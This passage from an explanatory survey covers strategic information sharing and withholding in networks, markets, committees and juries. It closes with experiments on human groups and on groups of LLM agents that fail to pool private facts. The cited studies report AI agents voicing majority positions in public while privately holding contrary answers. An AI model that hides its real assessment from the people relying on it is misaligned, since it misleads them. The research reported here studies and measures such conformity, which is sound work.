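The 2021 version extends this reasoning to any network. Anyone who has the information can tell anyone else at any time, and everyone sees who has told whom. Persson and colleagues work out who will end up informed by starting from the case where everybody knows and no further disclosure is possible. They then take each group that leaves out one person and check whether any member would gain by telling that person. They repeat this for smaller and smaller groups, using the results for larger groups to predict where each disclosure would lead. A group is stable if no member gains by telling anyone outside it, given what would follow.

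If people care only about who ends up knowing, not who told whom, this procedure always finds the same stable groups. The person who first has the information can then in effect choose her favourite of the stable groups that include her.

In a simpler version of the payoffs, each person gains b for every friend who knows and loses 1 for every person who knows. Suppose ten people form a line, each is friends with the people next to them, and the person at one end has the information. If b is 4.5, five people end up knowing. If b is 8.5, she tells nobody. If she told her friend, he and everyone after him would pass it on until all nine others knew, and she would lose 9 to gain 8.5. Stronger friendships can therefore reduce sharing, because they make friends more likely to pass the information on.

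People who already know can also hold each other to secrecy. Suppose four people form a line, b is 1.4, and agent 2 has the information. In one outcome, she tells agent 3 and it stops there. Each of them has one other friend and would gain 0.4 by telling that friend if the other agent stayed silent. But if either tells, the other will too, and each will end up 0.6 worse off than if both had stayed silent. Removing the friendship between agents 3 and 4 would spread the information further, because agent 3 would have nobody else to tell and agent 2 could safely inform agent 1 as well.

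This makes it hard to decide whom to tell first, for instance when an aid programme relies on word of mouth to announce a limited number of places. In an eleven-person example from Persson and colleagues, telling one of the two best-connected people informs only five people in total, while telling someone less central who has friends in both of their circles informs everyone.

The calculations assume that people understand the whole network and can see every disclosure. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is more plausible for craft skills than for stock tips. If agents 2 and 3 could leak the information unnoticed, their threats would no longer keep them quiet.

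### Telling rivals so that they hold back

A trader may tell a rival what she knows even if she expects nothing in return and does not care about him. In the model by Allmis and colleagues, several large traders simultaneously choose how much of an asset to buy or sell, and the price rises with their total purchases. One of them learns r, the total number of units they would have to buy to raise the price to the asset's true value. If r is negative, the asset is overpriced. The informed trader can tell all her neighbours or none, and they know she has learned something.

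Suppose each unit bought raises the price by 1, so a trader who buys x units when total purchases are X makes a profit of x(r − X). Suppose also that there are only two traders, and only one of them knows r. If she tells her neighbour r, each of them buys r/3. If she says nothing, her neighbour expects r to be 3 on average and buys 1 unit, so her best purchase is (r − 1)/2.

| r | Her profit if she tells him | Her profit if she keeps quiet |
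|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 6.25 |

When r is 1.5, her neighbour would buy too much if he heard nothing, leaving her little room to profit, so she tells him, which halves his purchase. When r is 6, telling him would double it, so she keeps quiet. When r is 0.3, the news would also make him buy less, but she prefers to let him drive the price above the true value and then bet against the asset by selling.

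She tells her neighbour the value of r if it is between 0.6 and 3. If she says nothing, he expects r to be 3, which in equilibrium must equal the average of the values she hides. This is higher than the average of all possible values, so he takes her silence as good news, the reverse of the sceptical belief that drives unravelling.

A trader with more neighbours is less willing to share her information, because each neighbour she tells becomes an informed competitor. If all traders are linked, the lower limit is 20 per cent of the upper limit with two traders, 50 per cent with five and 69 per cent with ten. The chance that she shares shrinks to zero as the number of traders grows.

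Selective sharing also makes the price harder to interpret. If the two traders in the example push the price up by 0.6, an outsider cannot tell whether r is 0.2 and the informed trader kept it secret, or r is 0.9 and she shared it. If she could not share at all, the price would reveal r exactly. The asset's original owners lose whenever she shares, because sharing lowers the price.

Firms that choose how much to produce without knowing demand are described by almost the same formulas as the traders, but in the standard model they never share information. Allmis and colleagues attribute the difference to who gains from better information. Customers benefit when firms are better informed, while traders' better information comes at the expense of the original owners.

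Timing appears to matter too. Firms in that literature typically commit to a sharing policy before they learn anything, whereas the trader decides after she has seen r. With two traders, her expected profit would be lower by 5/36 of the variance of r if she always told than if she never did, so she too would choose secrecy if she had to pick one of these two policies in advance.

If the traders can choose their links before anyone has news, they form closed cliques, as in Pin's model. Those most likely to receive news link to one another first.

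### Ratings that reward sharing

People may withhold information even when others' use of it would not reduce its value to them, because sending it may take effort that benefits only the recipient. Xu, Song and van der Schaar (2013), in *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents*, consider agents who repeatedly measure a changing quantity and can send their measurements to their neighbours. In a single round, an agent's payoff is the benefit of what she receives minus the effort of what she sends. Sending lowers her payoff whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium of a single round nobody sends anything.

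When the rounds continue, neighbours can withhold information from agents who do not contribute. On a network, however, an agent who receives less from a neighbour may not know why. The neighbour may be shirking, or may be following the rules by punishing someone who did. Xu and colleagues therefore give each agent a public rating, visible to her neighbours. A tamper-proof device attached to each agent recommends how much to send to each neighbour, checks whether she complied and updates her rating. Its recommendations are lower for neighbours with low ratings. (The ratings do a similar job to the public log in Buhai's model, which shows who is holding up a record.)

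Let B be an agent's benefit per round when everybody complies, C the cost of what she sends, and δ the weight she gives to the next round relative to the current one. The harshest punishment is never to send her anything again. If she complies for ever, her payoff is (B − C)/(1 − δ). If she stops, she gets B once and nothing afterwards. She therefore complies if

δB ≥ C.

Xu and colleagues prove that some rating system can sustain a given pattern of sharing if and only if this condition holds for every agent. The network matters because it determines how much each agent has to send and how much it receives.

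In their example with four agents, an agent who receives a total of s gets a benefit of 4 − 4/(1 + s), and sending costs 1 per unit. Total welfare is highest when every agent receives 1 unit. If the agents form a ring, each can send half a unit to each of her two neighbours. Her benefit is then 2 and her cost is 1, so the agents can sustain this exchange if δ is at least 0.5.

In a star, the three outer agents can receive information only from the centre, which would have to send 3 units for a benefit of 2. The centre would refuse, however patient it was, and the outer agents would then have no reason to send anything either. The ratings solve this because under them the centre is expected to send less and the outer agents are expected to send more. The table shows the best arrangement when δ is 1.

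| | Sends | Receives | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, each agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Star, if agents simply obeyed: centre | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Star, if agents simply obeyed: each outer agent | 0.33 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Star, with ratings: centre | 2.25 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Star, with ratings: each outer agent | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.29 |

Total welfare in the star falls only from 4 to 3.86. The loss grows in larger stars, where the centre has more agents to supply, and when agents are less patient.

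Ratings work better than tit-for-tat, in which each agent treats each neighbour as that neighbour treated her in the previous round. Under tit-for-tat, an agent on the ring who stops sending to one neighbour loses only that neighbour's information, which lowers her benefit from 2 to 1.33. This loss deters her only if δ is at least 0.75. With a public rating, she would lose the information from both neighbours.

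Permanent punishment is too harsh if the devices sometimes make mistakes, because innocent agents would gradually drop out until nobody shared. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest lowering a rating only with some probability and restoring it after a round of compliance. On the ring with δ = 0.8, a drop probability of 62.5 per cent is just enough if detection is perfect, because the expected loss, 0.625 × 0.8 × 2 = 1, equals what the agent saves by not sending. In simulations of networks with a few highly connected agents, welfare stayed within about 5 per cent of the best possible level even when the devices were wrong 10 per cent of the time.

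The system checks only how much agents send. In Xu and colleagues' model, agents cannot send false measurements, so the result does not show that ratings would keep them honest about what they send.

### Disclosing only to those who commit

Two parties who deal only once cannot rely on future punishment. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes this as a commitment problem, since neither side can credibly promise not to exploit information after seeing it. Confidentiality agreements help, but they require costly monitoring and lawsuits.

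DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate the problem with two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and the countries go to war if Country 2 rejects it. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, and could prove it by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

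Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting a war. A strong Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8, so it accepts a share of at least 0.7. A weak Country 2 wins with probability 0.2, so it accepts a share of at least 0.1. If Country 1 puts the chance that Country 2 is strong at only one in four, it does best to offer 0.1 and risk a war. By attacking the weak point, Country 1 would gain another 0.05 and Country 2 would lose 0.15.

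| When Country 2 is strong | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Country 2 refuses inspection and they go to war | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Country 2 admits inspectors without conditions | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Country 2 admits inspectors in return for a share of 0.8 and no attack | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A strong Country 2 would rather fight than admit inspectors without conditions, so disclosure does not unravel to full revelation. Both countries would prefer inspection with a binding promise.

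DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side choose a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other side's device before it discloses anything or acts. Country 2's device reveals Country 2's information only if Country 1's device will honour the agreed split and not attack. Otherwise it discloses nothing and punishes Country 1. With more than two players, those who comply still share their information with one another, which helps them coordinate the punishment, but they keep it from the player who deviated.

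With such devices, the players can achieve any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each of them at least as much as they could secure while the others were punishing them. Earlier work by Forges (2013) allowed conditional commitments but no proof of private information, so it could support only outcomes in which nobody gained by lying about what they knew. Devices that disclose unconditionally, as in Peters and Szentes (2012), support fewer outcomes because a player who has already disclosed is easier to exploit.

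Conditional promises can be circular, because two devices that each wait for the other to disclose would wait forever. In the main result, the devices avoid this by checking each other's identity, but they also reject a differently written program that would behave identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that can cooperate with a wider range of partners, but these programs leave each side a small possible gain from deviating.

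The theorem shows what agents could achieve, but many inefficient outcomes are also equilibria, and the agents would still have to settle on one equilibrium. They also need to be able to prove their private information, inspect each other's devices and make commitments they cannot undo. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that existing systems could not do this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

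Secure hardware could remove some of these demands. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who has to show an idea to a buyer, who could then use it without paying. In its proposal, each side sends an AI agent into a sealed computing environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain over the price. If the agents faithfully represent their owners and the hardware is secure enough to protect an idea of that value, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, and both sides do better than they would without the hardware. If the idea is worth more than the hardware can protect, the inventor reveals only as much as is safe.

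## How selective disclosure distorts collective decisions

When a group makes a single decision, one member's silence can change the outcome for everyone. The best choice may depend on facts that different members hold, as in the hidden-profile tasks that psychologists give to groups.

### A committee of three

A committee of three must choose between suppliers A and B, each equally likely to be the better one. Each member privately sees a signal that points to the better supplier 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others' signals. If the members pool their signals and follow the majority, they choose correctly whenever at least two signals are right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the committee chooses correctly 78.4 per cent of the time.

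One member, the advocate, now wants A regardless of which supplier is better. She has a signal only half the time, and the others cannot tell whether she has one. Her signal is verifiable, but she shows it only when it supports A. The other two want the better supplier and always share their signals.

The advocate can affect the decision only when the other two disagree, because one signal cannot overturn two that agree. The other two are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. The advocate shows a signal for A with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 if A is better and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if B is better.

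If the others ignore her silence, they toss a coin whenever they disagree and she shows nothing. Their accuracy is then

- 0.49 + 0.42 × (0.35 + 0.65/2) = 0.7735 when A is better
- 0.49 + 0.42 × (0.85/2) = 0.6685 when B is better

The average is 72.1 per cent. A sceptical pair would notice that she is silent 85 per cent of the time when B is better but only 65 per cent of the time when A is better. They would therefore choose B when they disagree and she shows nothing, which gives

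- 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.35 = 0.637 when A is better
- 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.85 = 0.847 when B is better

The average is now 74.2 per cent, the same as if she always showed any signal she had. If she did, the committee would have three signals half the time, with an accuracy of 78.4 per cent, and two signals the other half, with an accuracy of 0.49 + 0.42/2, or 70 per cent.

| | Right when A is better | Right when B is better | Right overall | Committee picks A |
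|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three have signals and share them | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 50% |
| Advocate shows any signal she has | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Advocate hides signals for B, others ignore silence | 77.35% | 66.85% | 72.1% | 55.25% |
| Advocate hides signals for B, others are sceptical | 63.7% | 84.7% | 74.2% | 39.5% |

Scepticism restores the committee's accuracy but not the balance of its errors. The other members choose A too often if they are naive and B too often if they are sceptical. When they are sceptical, the advocate also gets her way less often than if she had always disclosed her information.

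Scepticism does no harm here only because the two suppliers are equally likely to be better at the start. They remain equally likely when the other two members disagree and the advocate has no signal, so choosing B is as good as choosing A. If A had a 55 per cent chance of being better at the start, A would be the right choice in that situation, but the others would still respond to silence by choosing B. This would happen with probability 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21, and each time it would lower the chance of a correct choice by 0.1. The committee would be right 73.15 per cent of the time, compared with 75.25 per cent if the advocate always showed any signal she had.

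### Who is pivotal when members talk before a vote

Committee members often cannot prove what they know, and they may disagree about how much evidence justifies a decision. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) examines how the voting rule affects what such members say before the vote. A member's report matters only when it is *pivotal*, meaning it changes the outcome. So before deciding whether to lie, she should consider what the others must know and want for her report to be pivotal.

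In one example, three jurors try a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror has a signal that is right with probability p. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three signals indicate guilt, while a severe juror wants to convict if at least one does. Jurors know their own type but not the others', and each is cautious with probability q. They report their signals in a non-binding straw poll and then vote. A juror loses 1 if the verdict differs from the one she would choose knowing all three signals.

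Consider a severe juror whose signal indicates innocence, and who expects the others to report honestly. Under majority rule, her report is pivotal in two situations:

- The others are both cautious and both have guilty signals. If she falsely reports guilt, they convict, which is what she wants.
- The others are both severe and both have innocent signals. If she falsely reports guilt, they convict against her wishes, and she cannot outvote them.

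When p is 0.7 and her own signal indicates innocence, the others both have guilty signals with probability 0.21 and both have innocent ones with probability 0.37. If q is one half, a lie helps her with probability 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.0525 and hurts her with probability 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.0925. She therefore tells the truth. In general, she does so if

((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p)/[p³ + (1 − p)³].

A cautious juror with a guilty signal faces the same condition with q and 1 − q swapped. When p is 0.7, every juror can be honest if q is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Better signals widen this range because jurors are then more likely to have seen the same signal. When p is 0.9, the range is 0.26 to 0.74.

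If conviction requires a unanimous vote, the severe juror no longer risks anything by lying. She can still block the conviction with her own vote if the others turn out to be severe jurors with innocent signals. Her lie changes the outcome only when both of the others have guilty signals and at least one of them is cautious, and in that case she wants to convict. With the same numbers, this happens with probability 0.75 × 0.21 = 0.1575. The others know she has this incentive to lie, so they cannot assume that the straw poll is truthful.

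Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that under unanimity rule, members can reveal everything in equilibrium only if they all know that they would agree on the decision whatever the signals were. The theorem assumes that some combination of signals would persuade everyone to abandon the status quo, and that everyone agrees on which signals are stronger evidence for doing so. If full honesty is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under rules that require fewer votes.

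Under majority rule, jurors are honest only if they are uncertain about each other's biases. A juror who knew that the other two were cautious could exaggerate the evidence of guilt without risk. Coughlan (2000) had already shown that no voting rule can guarantee honesty in a straw poll when members' biases are known and differ. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a debate can discourage them from sharing what they know.

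Their theorem concerns full honesty only. It leaves open which rule leads to better decisions when members reveal part of what they know.

### When the speakers have evidence but no vote

The case against unanimity depends on speakers being able to both lie and veto the result. In *Deliberation, disclosure of information, and voting*, Jackson and Tan (2013) instead consider voters who consult experts with verifiable evidence. In this setting, unanimity can lead to more disclosure and higher total utility than simple majority rule.

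In a small example, three voters must decide whether to adopt a proposal that has a 60 per cent chance of being good. Two will vote for it if they think it is at least 40 per cent likely to be good, while the third needs to be 90 per cent sure. An expert who always wants the proposal to pass has proof of its quality half the time. She hides any proof that it is bad.

If the expert stays silent, the voters put the chance that the proposal is good at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43 per cent. That is enough for a majority, so under majority rule the proposal always passes and the expert does not need to show anything. The group is right 60 per cent of the time. Under unanimity, the expert has to convince the most reluctant voter, so she shows proof that the proposal is good whenever she has it. The group then adopts only proposals that she has proved to be good. This means it accepts half of the good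 proposals and rejects all the bad ones, so it is right 70 per cent of the time.

More disclosure does not always lead to better decisions. If the proposal were good with probability 0.8, the expert would still show her proof only under unanimity, but the group would now be right 80 per cent of the time under majority rule and only 60 per cent under unanimity, because the reluctant voter would reject every good proposal that came without proof. Jackson and Tan likewise find that the rule that produces the most disclosure need not produce the highest total utility.

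Unanimity may also encourage people to speak when speaking takes effort. Puca, Saral and Sepe combined theory with experiments and found that the voting rule made little difference when communication took no effort. When it took effort, what they call consensus unanimity, which is commonly used in jury trials, often did best because it led members to communicate more. They distinguish this from veto unanimity, which lets any member preserve the status quo and is the rule in Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model.

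### Rumours before a collective choice

On a network, information may have to pass through several people before a vote. Verifiable evidence can stop at a bias reversal, as Squintani showed, or at the edge of a like-minded segment, but any that arrives is true. A rumour may be false, so people who hear one must judge it by where it might have started.

In *Rumors and Social Networks*, Bloch, Demange and Kranton (2014) consider a group that must choose between 0 and 1. Unbiased agents want the choice to match the true state, while biased agents always want 1. The prior probability of state 1, π, is less than one half. One randomly chosen agent may then learn the state and start a message, true or false. Each recipient can either pass the message unaltered to all their neighbours or block it. Finally, everyone votes, and the probability that the group chooses 1 equals the share of votes for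 1.

The network is a tree, and everybody knows its shape and who is biased. Let b be the share of biased agents among those who could have started a message that agent i receives from neighbour j. A message of 1 arises either because the state is 1 or because the state is 0 and a biased agent started the message. If nobody on the way blocks messages of 1, agent i therefore believes that the state is 1 with probability

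π/[π + (1 − π)b].

This is at least one half if b is at most π/(1 − π). Unbiased agents pass on a message of 1 if this condition holds and block it otherwise. They always pass on a message of 0, which only an unbiased agent would start.

If only agent 5 in a line of eight agents is biased, a message that agent 4 receives from agent 5 could have come from any of agents 5 to 8, so the probability b that it came from the biased agent is 1/4. Agent 4 believes a message of 1 only if π is at least 1/5. Agent 6 is slightly more trusting, because a message it receives from agent 5 could have come from any of five agents. If π is between 1/6 and 1/5, agent 6 accepts messages of 1 from agent 5 and agent 4 blocks them, so claims that the state is 1 travel along the line in only one direction.

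Bloch and colleagues compare the network with a public broadcast, in which the message reaches everyone at once and nobody knows who sent it. Each unbiased agent then knows the sender could be any of the seven others, one of whom is biased, and believes a message of 1 if π is at least 1/8. Below that, nobody believes broadcasts of 1, and communication fails completely. On the network, agents 1 to 4 can still inform one another, as can agents 6 to 8, because they know no biased agent could have started a message within their part of the line.

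The table shows how often the group chooses wrongly if someone is certain to learn the state. In the column for honest communication, agent 5 still votes for 1 but passes on the truth.

| Initial chance that the state is 1 | Honest communication | Public broadcast | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% | 18.9% | 16.1% |
| 15% | 10.6% | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| 25% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

At 15 per cent, everyone believes a public broadcast, while agents 4 and 6 both block messages of 1 from agent 5. The network still does better than the broadcast, because its members know more about where a message could have started and can ignore the least credible messages.

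As with the advocate on the committee, suspicion changes which state produces more errors. At 10 per cent, agents on the network choose wrongly 48 per cent of the time when the state is 1 and 12.5 per cent of the time when it is 0. At 25 per cent, they believe every rumour, so they are always right when the state is 1 but wrong 23 per cent of the time when it is 0.

### When the filter fails

The filter works well when biased agents are at the edge of the network. If the only biased agent were at the end of the line, her neighbour would block her messages of 1, and the other seven could communicate freely. With π at 10 per cent, the group would choose wrongly 12.3 per cent of the time, close to the 11.3 per cent under honest communication.

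A biased agent in the middle does more harm. Agent 4 cannot tell whether a message of 1 started with agent 5 or with an honest agent beyond him, so she may have to block true messages along with false ones. Agent 5 himself blocks messages of 0.

Adding biased agents can also reduce their influence. With π at 26 per cent and only agent 5 biased, unbiased agents believe every message, and the group chooses 1 about 43 per cent of the time. If agent 4 is also biased, unbiased agents on both sides stop believing messages from the pair, and the share falls to 32 per cent. But if the two biased agents are agents 3 and 6, the share rises to 58 per cent, because no unbiased agent hears from a part of the line in which more than a third of the agents are biased. In models where opinions spread mechanically, like diseases, biased agents always gain influence as their number grows.

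Unbiased agents may share less information if they do not expect others to listen. In a line of five agents with a biased agent in the middle, there is an equilibrium in which everyone believes every message if π is 0.3. In another equilibrium, agent 4 ignores anything the biased agent passes on, so agent 2 does not forward claims that the state is 1. The chance of a wrong decision is 25.2 per cent in the first equilibrium and 26.8 per cent in the second.

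Silence is also harder to interpret when biased agents favour different outcomes. Bloch and colleagues give an example with nine agents. An unbiased agent at the centre is linked to three agents who always want 0 and one who always wants 1. Each of these four is linked to another unbiased agent at the edge. Suppose π is 0.45 and someone is certain to have learned the state. An edge agent whose neighbour wants 0 takes silence as a sign that the neighbour blocked a message of 1, and raises her estimate of the probability that the state is 1 to 67 per cent. The edge agent whose neighbour wants 1 lowers hers to 41 per cent. If neither hears anything, they vote for different outcomes, although both want the same thing.

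### Evidence about competitors

Members of a group may hold evidence about one another as well as about the decision. *Strategic Evidence Disclosure in Networks and Equilibrium Discrimination* (Baumann and Dutta, 2023) models candidates who all want a single prize, such as colleagues competing for a promotion. Each candidate is good with probability γ, independently of the others, and the manager who awards the prize wants it to go to a good candidate. Candidates know their own quality and obtain proof of it with probability q. They also obtain proof of each neighbour's quality with probability q, independently for each neighbour.

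In one equilibrium, candidates show good evidence about themselves and bad evidence about their neighbours, and withhold the rest. If the manager sees no evidence about a candidate with d neighbours, there are two possible explanations. Either the candidate is good but has no proof, or the candidate is bad and none of the d neighbours has proof. The manager's estimate that the candidate is good is therefore

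γ/[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − q)ᵈ⁻¹].

With γ and q both at one half, this is 50 per cent for a candidate with one neighbour, 67 per cent with two and 80 per cent with three. The more neighbours a candidate has, the more people could have exposed a bad one, so hearing nothing bad is a stronger sign that the candidate is good. When the manager has no evidence about anyone, she therefore prefers well-connected candidates, even though she has no prejudice and they are no better than others.

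However, a bad candidate with many neighbours is also more likely to be exposed. Baumann and Dutta prove that having more neighbours raises a candidate's overall chance of winning if evidence is scarce enough or good candidates are common enough, and lowers it if evidence is plentiful enough. For example, more neighbours help whenever (1 − q)γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1.

Their formulas can be applied to three candidates in a line, where the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each. In this example, the manager values a good winner so highly that she awards the prize unless she is sure every candidate is bad.

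| Chance of being good | Chance of each piece of evidence | Middle candidate wins | Each end candidate wins | A good candidate wins | A good candidate wins if nobody exposes neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 67.4% | 16.2% | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 40.4% | 28.6% | 81.3% | 71.9% |
| 20% | 90% | 16.8% | 21.1% | 48.6% | 46.2% |

The last column refers to another equilibrium, in which candidates show only good evidence about themselves. If there is no evidence about a candidate who exposes a neighbour, the manager concludes that this candidate is bad. Fear of this keeps everyone quiet about their neighbours, and all candidates have the same chance of winning. But the manager learns less, so she makes worse choices. If she can influence which equilibrium the candidates play, she therefore has to choose between a fairer process and a better-informed one.

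Baumann and Dutta show that in any equilibrium that meets certain robustness conditions, candidates reveal at least as much as when nobody exposes neighbours, and at most as much as when everybody does. Baumann and Dutta also suggest that when the manager has proof that several candidates are good, she could favour those with fewer neighbours. This would offset the advantage of well-connected candidates without losing information.

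### A limit on the loss from competition

In *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) ask how much a decision maker can lose when candidates choose how much to reveal about themselves. She selects candidates, up to a fixed number, to maximize their total quality. The researchers measure her loss as the ratio of the total quality she would achieve with full information to the total she achieves in equilibrium.

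Suppose a decision maker can choose only one of ten candidates, each of whom has quality 1 with probability one tenth and quality 0 otherwise. Without information, she picks a candidate of quality 1 a tenth of the time. With full information, she does so whenever there is one, which is 65 per cent of the time.

Each candidate wants only to be selected, and commits in advance to a way of revealing information, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. If all ten revealed everything, each would win a tenth of the time. But if one of them switched to revealing nothing, she would win whenever the other nine all had quality 0, which is 39 per cent of the time. If all ten revealed nothing, a candidate could gain by occasionally admitting to low quality, because she would look slightly better than the rest at all other times and would then win. In the symmetric equilibrium, the candidates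 reveal part of what they know, and the decision maker picks a candidate of quality 1 about 53 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.65/0.53, or about 1.24.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds 22.19, however many candidates there are. The bound holds under the following conditions:

- The candidates' qualities are independent of one another.
- No quality is negative, so selecting a candidate never does harm.
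- A candidate's benefit from being selected does not fall as her quality rises.

Candidates can differ in the distribution of their quality and in how much they benefit from being selected. If negative qualities are possible, the loss can be unlimited. A ratio of 22.19 would mean losing more than 95 per cent of the achievable value, but the true worst case may be much milder. Banerjee and colleagues show that the ratio can reach 2 even with identical candidates of the kind in the example, and that it cannot exceed 4 when all candidates have the same distribution of quality and care only about being selected. They have not shown that an equilibrium always exists in the general case, though one exists in two close variants of the model.

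The bound does not apply to candidates who decide what to show after seeing their evidence, as Baumann and Dutta's do. In the example with ten candidates, the decision maker would be better off if the candidates could not commit. If everyone knew that each candidate had proof of her own quality, unraveling would bring out all the evidence, and the decision maker would choose as well as with full information.

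## Evidence from human groups and AI agents

Groups often fail to use what their members know, even when everyone wants the same outcome. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the facts everybody shares favour a poor option, and the best option becomes clear only when members pool the facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985).

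*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four people must choose one of three refuges. Everyone knows that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. Everyone also knows that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, but that there is also a driveway. Each person knows one more fact.

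| Member | Fact that only this member knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the group should go to North Hill. The group can't work this out from any single fact, and the news about the supply truck, on its own, even seems to favour East Town.

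When people discussed three tasks of this kind, the share who chose correctly rose from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent among people who had all the facts from the start. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found the same pattern in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all of them. They also mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, a difference of two standard deviations.

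These results are not evidence of strategic withholding, because the members share a goal and gain nothing from silence. By chance alone, a fact is more likely to come up if more members know it. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact that all four know will come up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows.

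### When members are rivals

To test whether people withhold information for advantage, researchers have to change what group members stand to gain. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) gave three-person groups a hidden-profile task and had the members of some groups cooperate and the members of others compete with one another. Members who competed withheld more of the facts that only they knew. The difference was not significant for facts that everyone had, which makes sense because withholding such a fact leaves nobody less informed.

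Competing groups also made worse decisions. Toma and Butera traced this to members' reluctance to abandon their initial preference rather than to withholding information. In a second experiment, mistrust helped predict both how members shared information and how they used it.

People with selfish motives may also lie. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly Thing to Do When Sharing Information*, Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) let participants reveal, conceal or falsify each piece of information. Those with cooperative motives revealed the important facts that only they knew. Those with selfish motives tended to conceal or falsify these facts, which gave them the most influence.

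### Groups of language models

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a test for language models based on the hidden profile. It has 65 tasks, most of them for groups of four. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time when the facts were divided among them and they could not discuss. Accuracy before discussion is therefore low by design, and the result that matters is how much discussion improves it.

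Across 15 models, when the facts were divided among agents, they were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The best group, made up of copies of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67 per cent, while the same model with all the facts reached 98 per cent.

The gap persists in at least some newer models. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents that spoke in a fixed order solved 43 per cent of the tasks, while agents with all the facts solved 95 per cent.

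An agent might withhold a fact because it does not realize the fact matters, because it goes along with the majority, or because it expects to gain from silence. HiddenBench gives agents no reason to expect such a gain.

### Facts that do not seem to matter

Li and colleagues compared several ways of running the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicate | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
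|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and an objection to the leading option, for two rounds, before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents' main failure is not stating the facts, which they can evidently use once everyone has them. However, the size of the improvement depends on an unusually low baseline. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55 per cent on the full set of tasks after ordinary discussion, so the objection-and-vote procedure might improve its score by much less than the gain shown in the table.

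Forcing agents to disclose everything does not show why they were silent, because it would overcome both conformity and poor judgement about what matters. Li and colleagues tested how instructions affected GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks. The agents were right 23 per cent of the time after ordinary discussion, 37 per cent when told that others might have different information, and 47 per cent when told to share everything. Not knowing that others lack a fact therefore seems to be only part of the problem.

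An agent can also receive a fact and misunderstand it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes this from a failure to send the fact. It checks which facts reach the agent who makes the final prediction and compares that agent's predictions with those of the same model given all the evidence.

### Going along with the majority

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, asked agents for both a private and a public answer. In their main task, five copies of a model form a hiring panel and choose between two candidates. The stronger candidate is the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary agent also holds one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it sees four for the weaker and three for the stronger,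 and prefers the weaker. In some groups, up to three agents hold two extra findings for the stronger candidate and can identify the stronger candidate alone.

In each of three rounds, every agent publicly names a candidate and may disclose one of its own findings. Each agent is also asked separately for its private answer, with a promise that nobody will see the reply. A few disclosures would be enough to correct the group. If three agents each disclosed a finding for the stronger candidate and nobody disclosed one for the weaker, every ordinary agent would count at least five findings for the stronger candidate against four for the weaker.

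Mansuri and colleagues model the discussion with three rates:

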